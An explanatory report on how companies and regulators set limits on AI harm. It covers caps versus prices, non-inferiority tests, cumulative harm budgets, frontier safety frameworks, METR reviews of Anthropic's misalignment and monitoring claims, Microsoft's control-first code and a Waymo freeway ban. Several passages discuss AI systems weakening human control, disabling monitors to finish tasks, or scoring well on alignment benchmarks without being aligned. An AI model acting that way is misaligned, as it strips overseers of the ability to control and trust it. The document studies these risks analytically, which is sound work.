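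A cap on total harm can fail to protect vulnerable users. When they are a small share of all users, as in the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model could seriously harm them and still meet the cap. To protect a group, a limit has to apply to that group, so the developer needs some way to identify its members in the test data.

### When a price works better than a cap

A fixed limit on harm per unit of gain and a cap on total harm lead to different amounts of harm if the company misjudges how much gain it can get. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out whether a regulator's misjudgment causes a greater loss under a tax on pollution or a limit on it.

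Suppose the extra gain from another unit of harm falls by b with each unit already allowed, and the damage from another unit rises by d. Gain and damage are in the same units. The company has to choose its price or cap before it learns the true extra gain, which differs from its estimate by a random error with variance σ². On average, the advantage of the price over the cap is

σ² × (b − d) / (2b²)

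With b = 1 and σ² = 1, the price is better by 0.25 if d is 0.5, and the cap is better by 1 if d is 3. Under a price, the amount of harm varies with the company's error. This variation matters little if each unit of harm is about as bad as the last, but a lot if each unit is worse than the one before.

The thousandth wrong date does about as much damage as the first, so Weitzman's formula favours a price for minor factual errors. It favours a cap for harms that can overwhelm a hospital, discredit an election or put a system beyond human control, because each further increase can do much more damage than the last. The formula doesn't give the level of the cap, and it applies only if the company can measure harm well enough to enforce either rule.

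### Choosing a limit and staying under it

A limit needs a number that people can defend, but Meta based its 65% cap on reward-model win rates on a single failed version. One option is to base the limit on the people or product that the system would replace. For example, an AI writing assistant could be allowed no more false claims per article than human writers make. But if the assistant writes a hundred times as many articles, it could meet this limit and still produce a hundred times as many false claims, so the company would also need a limit on the total.

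A limit can also lead a team to treat any harm below it as acceptable. If the team's goal is the largest gain under a cap of 1, it has no reason to prefer harm of 0.2 to harm of 0.95, and it may offset any improvement in safety with a more aggressive version.

Measurement noise makes this worse. Suppose a team develops ten versions that each have true harm of 1.3, and its measurements have a standard error of 0.2. Each version has a 7% chance of measuring below the cap of 1, so there is a 50% chance that at least one will appear to meet it. If the company requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be below 1, that chance falls to about 0.3%.

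### Guardrails with a margin

A company can use a guardrail metric to protect users, as Facebook used one to protect engagement. Companies often check a guardrail by asking whether harm rose by a statistically significant amount. This is a poor test because a small experiment will usually show no significant increase even if harm rose.

Suppose testers check 200 outputs from each of two versions and find 4 harmful ones from the old version and 8 from the new. The rate of harmful outputs has doubled from 2% to 4%, but the difference is only 1.2 standard errors, so a company that blocks a launch only for a statistically significant rise would launch the new version.

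A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new version isn't much more harmful than the old one. Medical researchers use it to check that a new drug, which may be cheaper or easier to take than an existing one, isn't much less effective. Before the test, the company chooses a margin, the largest increase in harm it will tolerate. It then launches only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase is below the margin. In the example, the interval runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 5.3, so the new version would fail with a margin of 0.5 points.

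A new version that is as safe as the old one would need about 12,300 outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of passing with that margin. If the margin were 3% of the existing harm rate, or 0.06 percentage points, it would need about 855,000 from each. A company that can't collect that many has to accept a wider margin or find a more sensitive measure of harm.

### Many small launches

Even a strict margin allows harm to build up if each launch becomes the baseline for the next. Ten launches that each add 3% to harm add 34% in total, because 1.03¹⁰ is 1.34. Medical researchers call this problem biocreep, in which each new drug may be slightly worse than the last.

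A cumulative budget limits the total increase in harm across launches. Suppose a company allows harm to rise at most 10% above its January level over a year. Three launches that each increase harm by 3% would raise it by 9.3% in total. A fourth would bring the increase to 12.6%, so the company would have to reject it or first reduce harm elsewhere.

Adding up the results of separate tests is an unreliable way to track the budget. If each estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the sum of ten has a standard error of 6.3. The sum will also tend to be too low, because a launch is more likely to pass when its test happens to underestimate its harm. A better method is to keep a small random group of users on the January version all year and compare them with everyone else. This measures the total directly, but it requires maintaining an old version and withholding improvements from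 some users.

The company also has to decide whether launches that reduce harm can replenish the budget. If they can, teams have a reason to look for such changes, but a fall in spam could offset a rise in bullying. Separate budgets for different harms and groups would prevent that.

### A cap with a price below it

The two rules have different weaknesses, so a company can combine them. It first rejects any version if the upper end of the confidence interval for its harm exceeds an absolute limit or the remaining budget. It then launches the remaining version with the highest net benefit, or none if every net benefit is negative. When independent changes share a budget, the company can rank them by ratio instead.

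With a cap of 1 and a weight of 3, B exceeds the cap and D has a net benefit of −0.75. A has a net benefit of 1.40 and C has one of 0.44, so the company launches A.

The company should record that rejecting B gives up 2.6 units of net benefit. This loss might mean that the cap is too strict or that the company gives harm too little weight. The company might also have intended the loss, if the cap exists to protect people whose injuries it doesn't want to trade for any benefit. Someone outside the team that wants to launch B should decide which explanation is right, because a team under pressure to ship will nearly always conclude that the cap is too strict.

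A chatbot developer could use the combined rule by capping the rate of replies that encourage suicide and weighing minor factual errors against gains in usefulness. A large gain could then justify a few more wrong dates, but no gain could justify exceeding the cap.

### Limits in developers' safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks for catastrophic risks, and these mostly set limits on capabilities. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks whether a model could significantly help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks. It also tracks loss of human control, large-scale manipulation, and expert-level autonomous work, including AI research.

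A ratio of harm to gain is of little use for some risks. Microsoft tracks expert-level autonomous work as a risk, but that work is also much of what customers pay for. When the same measurement serves as both the gain and the warning sign, the ratio is always 1. Developers have to measure separately what a more capable model would do and how well their safeguards would contain it.

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define measurable tiers of systemic risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must explain how they use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for testing errors and for people getting around safeguards. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. This is an absolute limit in form, but each developer proposes its own tiers.

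The code also includes a comparison that resembles a non-inferiority test. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if, among other conditions, its scores on relevant benchmarks are at most negligibly higher. Models released since the code appeared generally must go through the full assessment before they can serve as a reference, which limits drift from one model to the next.

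Some frameworks let a developer relax its limits in response to competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

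Such clauses are defensible because, if a dangerous capability is already freely available, withholding another model that has it prevents little harm and gives up all of that model's benefits. But they can bring back the problem of many small launches. If developers take turns releasing models that are 3% riskier than the riskiest one available, ten releases raise the risk by 34%, and each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. OpenAI's conditions would prevent this only if the company measured overall risk from a fixed starting point.

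Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has become more flexible too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a dispute between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin criticized the policy's third version for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

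Amodei also argued that Anthropic can do more to raise safety standards across the industry "if the company practicing them is at the frontier". Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier company, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

If this benefit is real, a rule that left it out would be too strict. But it is very hard to measure, every leading developer could claim it, and it applies to almost any launch, because a company could lose its position by holding back any competitive model. A developer that wants to count this benefit should estimate how much influence it would lose by delaying a particular model for, say, three months, and compare that loss with the risk the delay would avoid. Comparing the benefits of the company's whole existence with the risk of one model would repeat the mistake of using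 an average rate for a marginal decision.

### Showing that a risk is low

For catastrophic risks, even stating the limit is difficult. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

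Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on a chain of claims, including that pervasive, undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such misalignment is 2% and the chance that safeguards fail is 40%. The combined risk is 0.8%, which is within a 1% limit. If the chance of misalignment were 3%, the combined risk would be 1.2%, which exceeds the limit. No existing test can distinguish a 2% chance of hidden misalignment from a 3% chance.

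Outside reviewers have repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while doubting the evidence for them. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations of the model.

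Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the August report for METR in October 2026 (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

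This finding matters for any limit because the main reason for the low rating will weaken as models improve. The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions.

A second review of the August report drew on much more non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had also updated that threshold since its previous risk report. A limit meant to trigger action is much less useful if experts with extensive access can't tell whether a model has passed it, or if its definition changes between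 assessments.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes the broader criticism that researchers have no agreed way to test whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken people's control over them. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If so, the benchmarks would themselves be overoptimized proxies. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk, even over a period of months.

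Switching to a ratio wouldn't avoid the difficulty of estimating harm, because a ratio needs that estimate and an estimate of the gain as well. If the estimated chance of a catastrophe could be wrong by a factor of 100, so could the exchange rate and the harm term in net benefit. With a limit, a developer can at least act on a rough upper bound, or on an early warning such as a capability test, without deciding how much gain would justify the risk.

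### Putting human control first

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and allows no loss of control in exchange for gains in the others. Microsoft's models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft published the code for consultation in September 2026 and had not yet used it in training, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it.

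This is a strict ordering. An option with more human control always ranks above one with less, however useful the second is, and usefulness decides only between options with equal control. Giving control a finite weight would not have the same effect, because a large enough gain in usefulness would then justify some loss of control.

A strict ordering can work well as an instruction to a model during a task. If an agent could finish a job only by disabling a monitor, it should leave the monitor on and report that it failed. The agent doesn't have to estimate the job's value, which also removes an opportunity for it to rationalize an exception.

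The ordering is harder to apply when a company chooses which model to release. Suppose one model accepts shutdown in 99.99% of tests and completes half of its tasks, while another accepts shutdown in 99.98% and completes 90%. If the difference in shutdown behaviour is real, a strict ordering favours the first model. Two measured rates will almost never be equal, so usefulness would rarely affect the choice. The company could instead treat all models above some level of control as equal, but that level would be an absolute limit, which the company would again have to justify.

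### Waymo and the freeway ban

Driverless cars can have a good average safety record and still be subject to a limit on specific behaviour. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, analysed more than 270 million miles of its driving through June 2026. Fortune reported in November that the company found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is a very good exchange rate when measured by injury crashes per mile.

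On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

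The ban could increase injury crashes. If passengers make the same freeway trips with human drivers, and Waymo's average safety advantage also holds on freeways, about 100 injury crashes would replace every 18 that the ban prevents. A regulator who considered only average crash rates would have let the cars continue.

But the average is weak evidence about this danger. Freeway construction closures account for a tiny share of the 270 million miles, so even bad behaviour there would barely change the overall figure. The mileage is also too small to establish much about deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Even if nobody had died in any crash involving a Waymo car, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

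Passengers and other road users share the benefit of fewer ordinary crashes, while a car that drives into a closure mainly endangers the workers and police officers there. California's limit covered only the roads where the problem had appeared, so Waymo could keep providing most of the measured benefit while it worked on a fix.
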